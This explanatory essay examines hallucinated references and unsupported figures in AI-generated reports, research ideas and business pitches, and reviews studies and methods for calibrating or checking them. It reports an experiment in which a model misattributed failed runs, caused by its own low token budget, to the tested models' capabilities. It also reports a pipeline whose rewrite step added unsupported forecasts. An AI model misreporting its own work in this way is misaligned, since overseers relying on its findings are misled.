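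The number of hallucinated references a study reports depends heavily on its standard of proof. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller study of computing education papers, began with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated after a conservative manual check. One of the 30 had a real title and the correct venue, but all of its authors were wrong, so a search by title alone would not have caught the error.

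References are also a poor measure of the quality of medical advice, because a paper with an invented reference may recommend the right treatment, and a model may cite a genuine paper alongside a dangerous dose. Clinicians would have to grade separately how accurate the advice is and how confidently it is stated. "The dose is 50 mg" and "the dose may be 50 mg, but ask a pharmacist" contain the same number, but a patient is more likely to act on the first without checking.

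### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which governs penalties for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, told journalists that the Deloitte report was "full of fabricated references". According to Fortune (2025), these included nonexistent academic papers, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Emails released by DEWR show that a journalist was asking about the report's court citations in late August. Deloitte then reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. It refunded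 more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, as CFO Dive reported, and sent the department a written apology (Deloitte, 2025).

The firm also disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o in its work, on a system the department had licensed. The July version had not mentioned this, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. The disclosure doesn't prove that GPT-4o wrote the false references, but language models are known to cite papers that don't exist.

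The department published a corrected version in October 2025. It replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

Deloitte also corrected the references in a shorter companion document. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) states that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. This may be true, since the firm had examined the department's rules and computer system as well as published literature. But if a finding stays the same when a reference is removed, the finding did not depend on that reference, though readers of the original could have thought it did.

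Rudge and the journalists could check references because court judgments and academic papers are public. They would have needed access to the computer system to check what Deloitte wrote about it. The corrections are therefore little evidence either way about whether the technical findings were right.

A later case is harder to assess than Deloitte's, in which the firm itself confirmed the errors. Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a KPMG publication contained many hallucinations, alongside GPTZero's warning about invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text. Neither incident shows how often consultants' reports contain invented material.

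### Models doing a research group's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff already knew what an acceptable result looked like. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

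An accurate figure can support a false conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a token budget, which limits how much text the models can process or write. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models' capabilities.

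The 22% was a real measurement, unlike VerticalIQ's 40%, and anyone who recounted the failed runs would have confirmed it. But to find the error, a reader had to look at the experiment's settings and know that the limit was too low.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. In the October test, models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement. For example, when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it crammed too much information into a graph, although it had many examples to follow.

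Epoch's 100% is the standard it expects from staff, not a score they achieved in the test. Staff might also miss some of the criteria, so the gap between 65% and 100% doesn't measure the difference between models and people.

Current models do meet that standard on some simpler work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release, and in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he says he thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly "simple errors or hallucinations". This is one user's opinion, but it fits the decline in Charlotin's count and the mistakes Epoch found, which were mostly failures of judgement.

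### The cost of a check

The errors in these fields differ greatly in how much work it takes to find them.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| A court case or paper exists | Look up the citation | About a minute |
| The source supports the claim | Read the source | Minutes to hours, and some expertise |
| A court decision is still valid | Use a citator | Usually a paid subscription |
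| An experiment shows what its author concludes | Examine the settings and repeat it | The data and technical knowledge |
| A government computer system follows the rules | Review the system again | Access that outsiders don't have |
| A new product will save $10 million a year | Build it and run a trial | Months of work and a willing customer |

Invented citations are the best-documented errors at least partly because they are the easiest to prove, so counting them can't show that models make more mistakes about citations than about savings or market shares. Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to the best setting for catching invented material, because it has large indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. They expect such errors to be more common in government reports, clinical records and company documents. That is plausible, but they measured only scientific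 references.

An easy check also has to be worth someone's time. In court, an opponent who finds an invented case can use it against the other side, but a volunteer peer reviewer gains little by looking up 50 references, which may be why so many invented ones survive review. Looking up references is also becoming less reliable, because Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

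Even if someone built and sold VerticalIQ's chatbot, buyers might never properly test the promised 70% cut in misrouting. If misrouting fell by 30% after a company installed the chatbot, the cause could be the chatbot, a reorganisation of the support teams or a quieter year. Separating these causes would require a comparison group of similar helpdesks without the chatbot, and few buyers would pay for that after buying the product.

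## Ideas as hypotheses: what happened when generated ideas were tested

Few buyers would pay for a controlled trial of VerticalIQ's chatbot, but a defender of generated ideas could answer that a pitch is a proposal for such a trial, so it doesn't have to be true when someone writes it. Nobody asks an inventor to prove that a product works before building it. A precise guess is also easier to test than a vague one. On this view, a company should generate many ideas, test the most promising and drop the rest, without worrying about where the figures came from.

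The objection is right about only some parts of a pitch, and the tests so far give it mixed support. Consumers liked a model's product ideas better than students' ideas. Reviewers preferred a model's research ideas to experts' ideas, but the preference disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. A model's advice seems to have helped some small businesses and harmed others. None of these tests compared the figures in a generated idea with evidence, so the results help us judge the quality of the ideas but not the truth of their factual claims.

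### When an erratic source is useful

Most work requires consistent quality, but generating ideas doesn't, because a company can discard the bad ones and develop only the best. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that "variance is your friend". They draw on earlier work by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, in which the best idea in a set improves if the set is larger, the average idea is better or quality varies more. A language model can produce many ideas at almost no cost, and its inconsistency could be an advantage.

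But somebody has to recognise the best idea. Suppose a company collects ten ideas from one source and picks the one with the highest score. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, then:

expected quality of the chosen idea = average quality + r × standard deviation of quality × 1.54

Here r is the correlation between an idea's score and its real quality, and 1.54 is the expected number of standard deviations between the best of ten ideas and the mean. The table uses invented averages and standard deviations to compare two sources of ideas. The steady source has an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the erratic one has an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 20.

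| Correlation between score and quality | Chosen idea, steady source | Chosen idea, erratic source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect selection) | 65.4 | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| 0.2 | 53.1 | 51.2 |
| 0 (random selection) | 50 | 45 |

The erratic source is better only if r is above about 0.32. Below that, the company can't tell the brilliant ideas from the bad ones well enough to benefit from the variation. Unsupported figures can lower r. If the model makes up its figures, and raters give more credit for a loss of $15 million than for one of $5 million, the scores depend partly on which number the model happened to write.

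### Guesses and statements of fact

VerticalIQ's design and target customers fit the objection well, because they are choices rather than claims. The 70% cut in misrouting is a forecast, and it would do little harm if the pitch labelled it a guess.

The claim that "40% of tickets go to the wrong team" is different because it describes helpdesks as they are now. Trying out the chatbot would be an expensive way to check it.

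Claims like this also influence which idea gets a trial. Suppose a company has two pitches and can afford to test only one. VerticalIQ is forecast to save $10 million a year. The other idea is forecast to save $3 million, and its author measured the problem first. The company picks VerticalIQ, but its own misrouting rate turns out to be 10%. Under the earlier assumptions about tickets, delays and wages, a chatbot that cuts misrouting by 70% would save it about $2.6 million. The trial confirms the 70% cut, but the company has chosen the less valuable idea and may never find out, because it didn't test the other one.

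A company with two pitches and its own ticket log should have checked the 40% before the trial. But a company with a hundred pitches will probably check only a shortlist. It will have chosen that shortlist partly on the basis of unchecked figures, so a pitch that loses its place to one with invented figures never gets checked.

### What students said they would buy

The weakest way to test an idea is to ask people what they think of it. Terwiesch and colleagues used 200 product ideas from an MBA course taught in 2021, before language models were widely available. The 50 students had to think of physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. One student idea was a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds down or comes off for walking.

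In May 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 write 200 more ideas. It wrote half from the instructions given to the students and half after also seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans then rated each idea without knowing its source. They chose one of five answers from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", which the researchers scored evenly from 0% to 100%. A separate panel rated novelty.

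| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas among the top 40 | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4, with six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to reach the top tenth (17.5% against 2.5%). The difference in average purchase intent was smaller. GPT-4 led by six to nine points, which is about a quarter to a third of the distance between one answer and the next. A score of 46.4% doesn't mean that 46.4% of people would buy the product, because the score would be 50% if everyone answered "might or might not purchase".

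GPT-4's higher average score is enough to explain why it produced most of the top 40 ideas. Greater variation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the quality of its ideas varied about as much as that of the students' ideas. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of seven points, a value chosen here because it fits, the differences in averages would put about 4 or 5 student ideas in the top 40, along with 12 or 13 from GPT-4's first set and 23 from its second. That is close to the actual result of 5, 15 and 20.

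GPT-4's ideas were also more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity by turning each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing every pair. The students' ideas scored 0.77 and those GPT-4 wrote from the same instructions scored 0.59, with higher scores meaning more variety. Having a model refine its ideas twice to make them bolder didn't help (0.58), partly because many of the refined products had added scents. Giving the model randomly chosen personas raised the score to 0.76. A company that wants a wide range of ideas to test therefore can't rely on a model's randomness to provide it.

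The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 was just better at describing ideas. They had it rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style, which increased the average length from 63 words to 82, and showed them to new raters. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 2.3 points. This limits the argument's second premise, that readers take detail as a sign of knowledge, because fluent writing and extra words hardly affected what people wanted to buy. But the rewriting was meant to change the style, not to add market statistics. The students had also been trained in pitching, so Terwiesch and colleagues accept that GPT-4 might have an advantage over less practised writers.

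Purchase intent is a sensible measure for cheap consumer products. The study cites work by Kornish and Ulrich showing that average purchase intent in the target market is the best indicator of an idea's future value. The raters were also the intended customers, and a student who owns high heels can judge whether folding ones would be useful. Few readers could judge the VerticalIQ pitch from experience. Purchase intent still doesn't show whether people would buy these products, since nobody made or sold them for the study.

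Boussioux and colleagues, in a study described by Terwiesch and colleagues, tested ideas that were closer to business pitches. They compared ideas from a public contest for sustainable businesses with ideas from a model guided by people. The model's ideas scored higher for strategic viability but lower for novelty. Here too, raters judged written proposals, not businesses that anyone had started.

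### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A stronger test is to carry the ideas out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) prepared for such a test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study of research proposals for better ways to prompt language models. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 5% that remained.

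Every proposal had to be detailed, following a template that asked for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and in a small trial experts guessed the source correctly half the time, no better than chance. In 298 reviews, 79 researchers rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to establish the difference in feasibility.

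A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether these judgements held. Each of 43 researchers received one randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. The model had generated 24 of the ideas and experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores below are out of 10.

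| Criterion | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four criteria. On effectiveness, the model's ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind. The evidence for this larger drop is stronger than the evidence that the model's ideas ended up worse. When the researchers counted each idea once, the differences between the two groups' final scores were not statistically significant. The differences were significant on most criteria when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

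Poor execution of the model's ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Researchers spent less time on them (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for following the original idea. Random assignment also meant that researchers had not picked the ideas with the highest scores, which often drop on a second measurement because some were high by luck.

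Si and colleagues found a better explanation in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. One called the result "pretty hard to predict" but thought a successful version would deserve a place at any conference. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

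Some of the model's plans also called for more than researchers could practically do. A major reason for the high excitement scores of one proposal, *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting*, was a planned study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. The same thing happened to five other ideas from the model and to none from the experts. Leaving out all six didn't change the main results, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the fall in scores.

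These plans count against the objection even where it looked strongest. A planned experiment contains no factual claim to check, yet the plans still earned credit for work that was easy to describe and hard to carry out. Requiring a description of every step didn't prevent this or guarantee clarity. One researcher found the assigned idea so vague that the team had to cancel the project.

The scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. Such correlations would make r low in the formula for choosing among ten ideas, and a company would gain little from having more ideas or more varied ones. However, the reviews after the experiments measure quality imperfectly, and 43 projects are too few to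 estimate these correlations precisely.

The study supports the objection that ideas should be tested, since testing exposed weaknesses that reviewers had missed when reading the proposals. But testing is expensive, which is why people seldom do it. Each project cost about $2,700 at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, before computing and reviews. In the first study, each review of a proposal cost $25, and most proposals needed only two or three. An organisation with a hundred ideas will probably still choose among them by reading their written descriptions.

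Both studies covered one kind of computing research and used a 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller for current models. The effectiveness scores measured whether a method worked, and Si and colleagues did not check the factual claims in the proposals. A proposal could misdescribe earlier research and still lead to a good experiment.

### Advice to Kenyan businesses

The closest evidence on business ideas comes from a field experiment that measured financial results. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses, including fast-food stalls, poultry farms and shops offering internet access. They randomly chose 322 owners to receive a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, including how to carry them out. The other owners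 received a standard business guide, which only one person in the study later mentioned when describing changes to their business.

The researchers asked about revenue and profit in four surveys over the next two months. They found no clear average effect, but a comparison they had planned in advance showed that the effect depended on how well the business had been doing before the experiment. Owners whose businesses had been performing above the median earned about 15% more with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those below the median earned about 8% less. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, revises the loss to nearly 10%.

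The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. After correcting for the number of effects tested, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, where 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between the two groups also met that threshold. The owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves.

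Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, averaging nearly 24 suggestions per owner. The researchers trained a program to guess whether a business was in the stronger or weaker group, and it did no better than chance using either the questions or the answers.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses used the advice differently. Among weaker businesses without an assistant, 39% of descriptions of recent changes mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was 12 percentage points higher among those with one. Discounts and advertising lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. Owners of stronger businesses more often made changes that suited their own situation. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, another found a different source of power for blackouts, and a third introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

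These results show that specific ideas can be valuable. Renting out gaming accessories is a more specific idea than "lower your prices", and it needs no market statistics. It is useful because it fits a business whose customers already come to use computers, and the owner can judge that fit better than the model can. Adding a figure such as "40% of tickets" makes a pitch more specific but doesn't make it fit the buyer better.

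*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) concludes that the owners' judgement made the difference, and that people with weak judgement may follow "plausible-sounding but misleading advice". This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the losses, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random while the owners chose which suggestions to follow. Stronger businesses may also have had more money to try new things, or customers who were easier to sell to. Two months may be too short for advertising to pay off.

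The experiment also didn't record whether the assistant's factual statements were correct. Advice can be bad even if every claim in it is true. For example, it's true that customers like discounts, but a discount can ruin a business with thin margins. An owner might also profit from an idea that the assistant supported with an invented figure.

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and those firms found 44% more uses for it. The trial tested learning from real companies' experience, so it doesn't show whether a model's own advice would have had the same effect.

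### Proteins, where a test is quick

Some fields can treat every detailed proposal as a guess to be tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes proteins that the company's models designed to bind to particular targets. A protein design is extremely specific, since it determines the molecule's shape and its exact chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds.

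Laboratory tests detected binding in only 35 of 322 small proteins designed with GPT-6.2, or 10.9%, with at least one success for each of the five targets, according to a news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The news report compares the result with a 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, though that rate comes from a separate experiment. Success was much more common when GPT-6 models redesigned parts of proteins that already bound their targets. In one such test, 128 of 182 new sequences worked, or 70%.

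Nobody treated a design as evidence that it would bind, so the 287 that failed the first test misled no one. The test also measured the property the designers wanted, although binding is only a first step towards a useful drug. A business pitch combines a product design with claims about existing customers and markets, and those claims can be false even if a trial of the product succeeds.

Testing more ideas also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each design independently has a 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success. A company that can afford to launch only one product, with the same chance of success, has an 89% chance of failing and may take a year to find out.

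## Matching the detail to the evidence

A company that can't test every idea can still ask for pitches whose detail matches the writer's evidence. A writer with no support for "40% of tickets" can make the claim vaguer, leave it out, look for a source or label it a guess. Researchers have automated parts of this, mostly for factual questions rather than business ideas. Every method either loses information or takes time, and writers have little reason to use one if raters give them no credit for it.

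### Saying less

People who are unsure often give a less precise answer, such as "in spring" instead of "on 12 April". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to make a language model do the same. They prefer this to a hedge such as "I think there's an 80% chance", because an 80% confident model may not be right 80% of the time. Their method has five steps:

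1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Have a model list the distinct answers, and count how many samples match each one.
3. Start with the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016.
4. At each stage, have a model write one claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
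5. Use questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 samples a claim has to cover.

Suppose we ask a model for the size of the ITSM market and sample 100 answers. In this invented example, 34 are $10 billion, 22 are $12 billion, 14 are $8 billion, 12 are $14 billion, 10 are $5 billion and 8 are $25 billion.

| Answers in the set | Samples covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 34 | The market is worth $10 billion |
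| Add $12 billion | 56 | $10–12 billion |
| Add $8 billion | 70 | $8–12 billion |
| Add $14 billion | 82 | $8–14 billion |
| Add $5 billion | 92 | $5–14 billion |
| Add $25 billion | 100 | $5–25 billion |

A company would use the questions with known answers to choose a row. Suppose it accepts that 10% of its claims will be false, has 500 such questions, and tries a rule that each claim must cover at least 80 samples. If the rule's long-run error rate were exactly 10%, about 50 of the 500 claims would be false, but there could easily be only 45 by chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the company would need to find at most 38 false claims, or 7.6%. Jiang and colleagues use a more conservative test. If the rule passes, the pitch would give the market size as $8–14 billion, which includes Fortune Business Insights' estimates for both 2024 and 2025, rather than $8–12 billion,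 which includes only the 2024 estimate.

In general, the method guarantees that:

P(long-run error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Here ε is the error limit (10% in the example) and α is the accepted risk (5%) that a lucky set of questions makes an unsafe rule look safe.

The guarantee held when Jiang and colleagues tested it on new questions from SimpleQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. But the error limits on SimpleQA ran from 55% to 95%, which made the guarantee less useful there. The limits were presumably this high because the small model they used, Llama-3-8B, knew few of the answers. They also report that their approach let a small model beat GPT-4o's score of 38.2% on SimpleQA, but they had changed the marking so that vague answers lost no points, while GPT-4o's score came from the ordinary marking.

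A claim can become too vague to be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims in a single pass, without the 100 samples, and gave it the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. At a moderate confidence level, it gave only the year. At a higher level, it wrote that the birthday was "not a typical or common birthdate". A wide range for a business figure can still help. If a pitch put the misrouting rate between 5% and 60%, a buyer would at least learn that the writer didn't know the rate and that the company's own ticket log was the place to look.

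The more serious weakness is that samples can agree on a false answer. If sales brochures often repeat that 40% of tickets go to the wrong team, 95 of 100 samples might give that figure, and the method would leave it unchanged. Testing on questions with known answers allows for such mistakes on average, but only if those questions resemble the new one. Trivia questions and Google searches are a poor substitute for questions about unpublished helpdesk facts, and a company would struggle to collect 500 measured misrouting rates.

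### Dropping weak claims

A simpler approach is to leave out the claims most likely to be wrong. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to do this when a user specifies what share of a text's facts must be correct. Mistral first wrote biographies, which GPT-4 split into separate facts. Mistral then classified each fact as true or false, which gave a measure of its confidence in that fact. A program removed the least certain facts until enough of the rest agreed with Wikipedia. The researchers then trained Mistral on the shortened biographies so that it could write such texts directly.

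They tested it on 183 other people. The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each standard.

| Method | At least 80% of facts correct | At least 90% correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request that states the standard | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Training, plus the same request | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to include only facts it was confident about didn't help. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still contained an error at the strictest setting. The trained model met the 80% standard more often when asked for 100% than when asked for 80%, since a biography without errors meets both standards.

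A biography can be entirely correct because it contains only one safe fact, so the 23.6% means little unless we know how much information the biographies still contained. Gong and colleagues plot this but don't publish the numbers. They define informativeness in two ways, as the number of facts, right or wrong, and as the number of verified facts relative to the text's length. They do report that, at about 90% accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained slightly more facts than the untrained model's. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of text.

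Removing a whole claim often discards something true. For example, a model may have low confidence in the day Amelia Earhart was born but high confidence in the year. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares removing doubtful claims to making them less specific. In the second method, the model rates its confidence in every claim, writes a series of less specific versions of each doubtful one, and keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. This needs far fewer model calls than taking 100 samples, but it relies on the model's stated confidence.

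Goren and colleagues scored the methods on errors and on how much information survived, counting a claim as more informative if it fits fewer people or things. Across five models and two sets of factual questions, replacing claims with vaguer ones consistently gave a better trade-off than removing them, improving the combined score by up to 35.61%.

Removing figures from a pitch can also hide the assumption behind the idea. If an editor deleted the 40%, the six hours and the figures that depend on them, the pitch would describe VerticalIQ only as a chatbot that helps IT departments handle requests. Every remaining sentence might be true, but readers would no longer see that the product is worth buying only if many tickets are misrouted.

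### Looking things up

A search can add evidence for a detail, unlike making the detail vaguer or deleting it. Some PBIG teams gave their systems web access, but mainly to find ideas and background information.

*Agent Ideate* (Kanumolu, Urlana and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. One component summarises the patent, another picks two keywords from the summary, and a third searches the web for existing products that match them. The system then writes an idea meant to differ from those products. A "validator" checks the idea's format, length and originality, but its instructions don't mention figures. For a patent like SAP's, a search for keywords such as "chatbot" and "vocabulary" might find rival chatbots, but would be unlikely to find a misrouting rate, because the patent doesn't mention that problem.

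Kanumolu and colleagues had a language model compare ideas written with and without search. The ideas written with search won 86% of comparisons in computer science, 38% in materials chemistry and 12% in language processing. The judge used PBIG's six criteria, none of which covers the accuracy of figures, so even the 86% is not evidence that search made the claims more reliable.

The contest's human ratings don't show whether search helped either. The team submitted the version that the model judge had preferred in each field, so only its computer science ideas used search. The team ranked first for market size in computer science, but it also ranked first in language processing, where its ideas came from the version without search. Its paper is also unreliable about its own results. The text describes the chemistry ideas as highly innovative but technically weak, while the table ranks them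 fifth for innovativeness and first for technical validity.

Another team in materials chemistry searched for more relevant facts. After drafting ideas, its system looked up each market's size and growth, main competitors and barriers to entry. A model used summaries of the results to choose the best idea, and a final step condensed it into PBIG's four fields. That step checked the number of characters but did not compare the figures with the search results. Human raters put the team first for market size with a rating of 1,017, but MK2, which used no search, had 1,013. With a four-point lead, the team would be expected to win 50.6% of comparisons with MK2.

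MARGEN, which writes market reports from Amazon's order records, has better evidence, but its review step can add unsupported figures. The component that reviews a draft receives images of the pages, not the database or the queries, and the component that rewrites the draft can't run new queries. In an example published by Koshkin and colleagues, the reviewer's feedback called for financial projections under several scenarios. The rewrite added optimistic, middle and conservative versions with a return on investment for each. Calculating that return requires the cost of carrying out the new strategy, which past orders are unlikely to contain. The reviewer still raised its scores for clarity and layout from 9 to 10.

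Their sample reports contain similar forecasts, including a "10-15% increase in year-round sales stability" from new distribution partnerships. The report doesn't define sales stability, so nobody could check whether it had risen by 10%.

Koshkin and colleagues also wrote instructions for a separate verifier, which would run its own database queries and list every number in a report that didn't match the results. This is much closer to the kind of check that would be useful for a pitch. It could catch a sales total copied incorrectly from a query, but not a baseless forecast. They describe the verifier as preliminary and give no results for it. A full report costs about $1 and takes seven minutes to produce, so the cost of a few more queries doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to checking reports this way.

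### Scoring support separately

A writer who replaces "40%" with "unknown" gains nothing under PBIG's criteria and may lose marks, because the need validity criterion favors ideas with a large financial return. A rating form could remove this disadvantage by scoring a claim's clarity separately from the evidence for it.

Researchers already assess evidence separately from clarity or apparent quality in other kinds of text. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, has a model score one criterion at a time, using a checklist for each. One criterion is how accurately an idea uses earlier papers, and another is how clear and well defined its problem is. *IdeaScientist* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that assess whether an idea appears good from tests of whether evidence supports its claims. Koshkin and colleagues' form for scoring finished reports also has separate questions on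 clarity and on how well the data support the conclusions, though their reviewer didn't use the form when asking for revisions.

Results from *Tree-of-Ideas* suggest that scoring groundedness separately can reveal a weakness that an overall rating would hide. When a model wrote research ideas from the topic alone, model judges gave them 3.83 out of 10 for groundedness and between 4.59 and 5.20 on the other criteria. The paper's system, which traces how earlier studies build on one another, scored 7.00 for groundedness. Human experts saw a smaller difference, 5.22 against 7.17. Novelty and groundedness can also change by different amounts. Removing one part of the system lowered novelty from 6.36 to 5.11 but groundedness only from 7.00 to 6.67.

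However, both the model judges (7.00 against 6.01) and the experts (7.17 against 6.83) also rated the system's ideas higher for groundedness than ideas taken from published papers. A system designed to follow citations may be better at displaying its sources than at choosing sound ones. A support score would have the same weakness if raters looked for references without opening them.

Combining the scores would undo much of the benefit. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) proposes rating documents that models draft for investment banks on seven scores from 0 to 5, then averaging them. The scores measure, among other things, whether a reviewer can trace each claim to a source, whether the model added unsupported material and whether the document is useful for a decision. With equal weights, a document with 0 for traceability and 5 for everything else would average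 4.29, almost the same as the 4.30 that Claude Opus 4.7 scored in tests with four model judges. A bank that looked only at the average could accept a document whose claims nobody could trace.

For business pitches, the clarity score could be PBIG's existing specificity scale. Raters could then score support for up to three figures on which the case for the product depends:

| Support score | What earns it |
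|---|---|
| 0 | The pitch states the figure as a fact, without a source or calculation |
| 1 | The pitch labels the figure a guess or still to be measured |
| 2 | The pitch gives a calculation and all its assumptions |
| 3 | The rater has opened the source and found the figure there, for a comparable case |

The pitch would get the lowest of these scores, so a well-sourced market size couldn't compensate for an invented misrouting rate. VerticalIQ would keep its 3s and 4s for clarity but get 0 for support. "Not yet measured" would score higher than an unsupported "40%", much as Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme favours "I don't know" over a wild guess.

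This form is a proposal. PBIG didn't use one like it, and the studies above concern research ideas, market reports and bank documents. A fair test would give the same pitches to two groups of experts, with a different form for each group, and then check the figures in the pitches each group selected.

At five minutes a figure, checking three figures in each of a hundred pitches would take 25 hours. Checking only a shortlist of ten would take two and a half hours, but invented figures might already have influenced the shortlist. A program could prevent this by hiding the numbers in the first round, so that raters see "X% of tickets go to the wrong team". They could still judge whether the product was clear and the problem worth investigating, but a writer who had measured the problem would get no credit for it until the second round.

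### VerticalIQ, rewritten

PBIG's 300-character limit leaves enough room for honest labels. This version of VerticalIQ's product description has 297 characters:

> A chatbot could send IT helpdesk requests to the right team in firms with 10,000 or more staff. The misrouting rate and the resulting delay have not been measured. Assuming 125,000 tickets a year and a cost of $50 per hour of delay, each percentage point of misrouted tickets would cost $62,500 a year for every hour those tickets are delayed. Fortune Business Insights puts the IT service management market at $13.6 billion in 2025.

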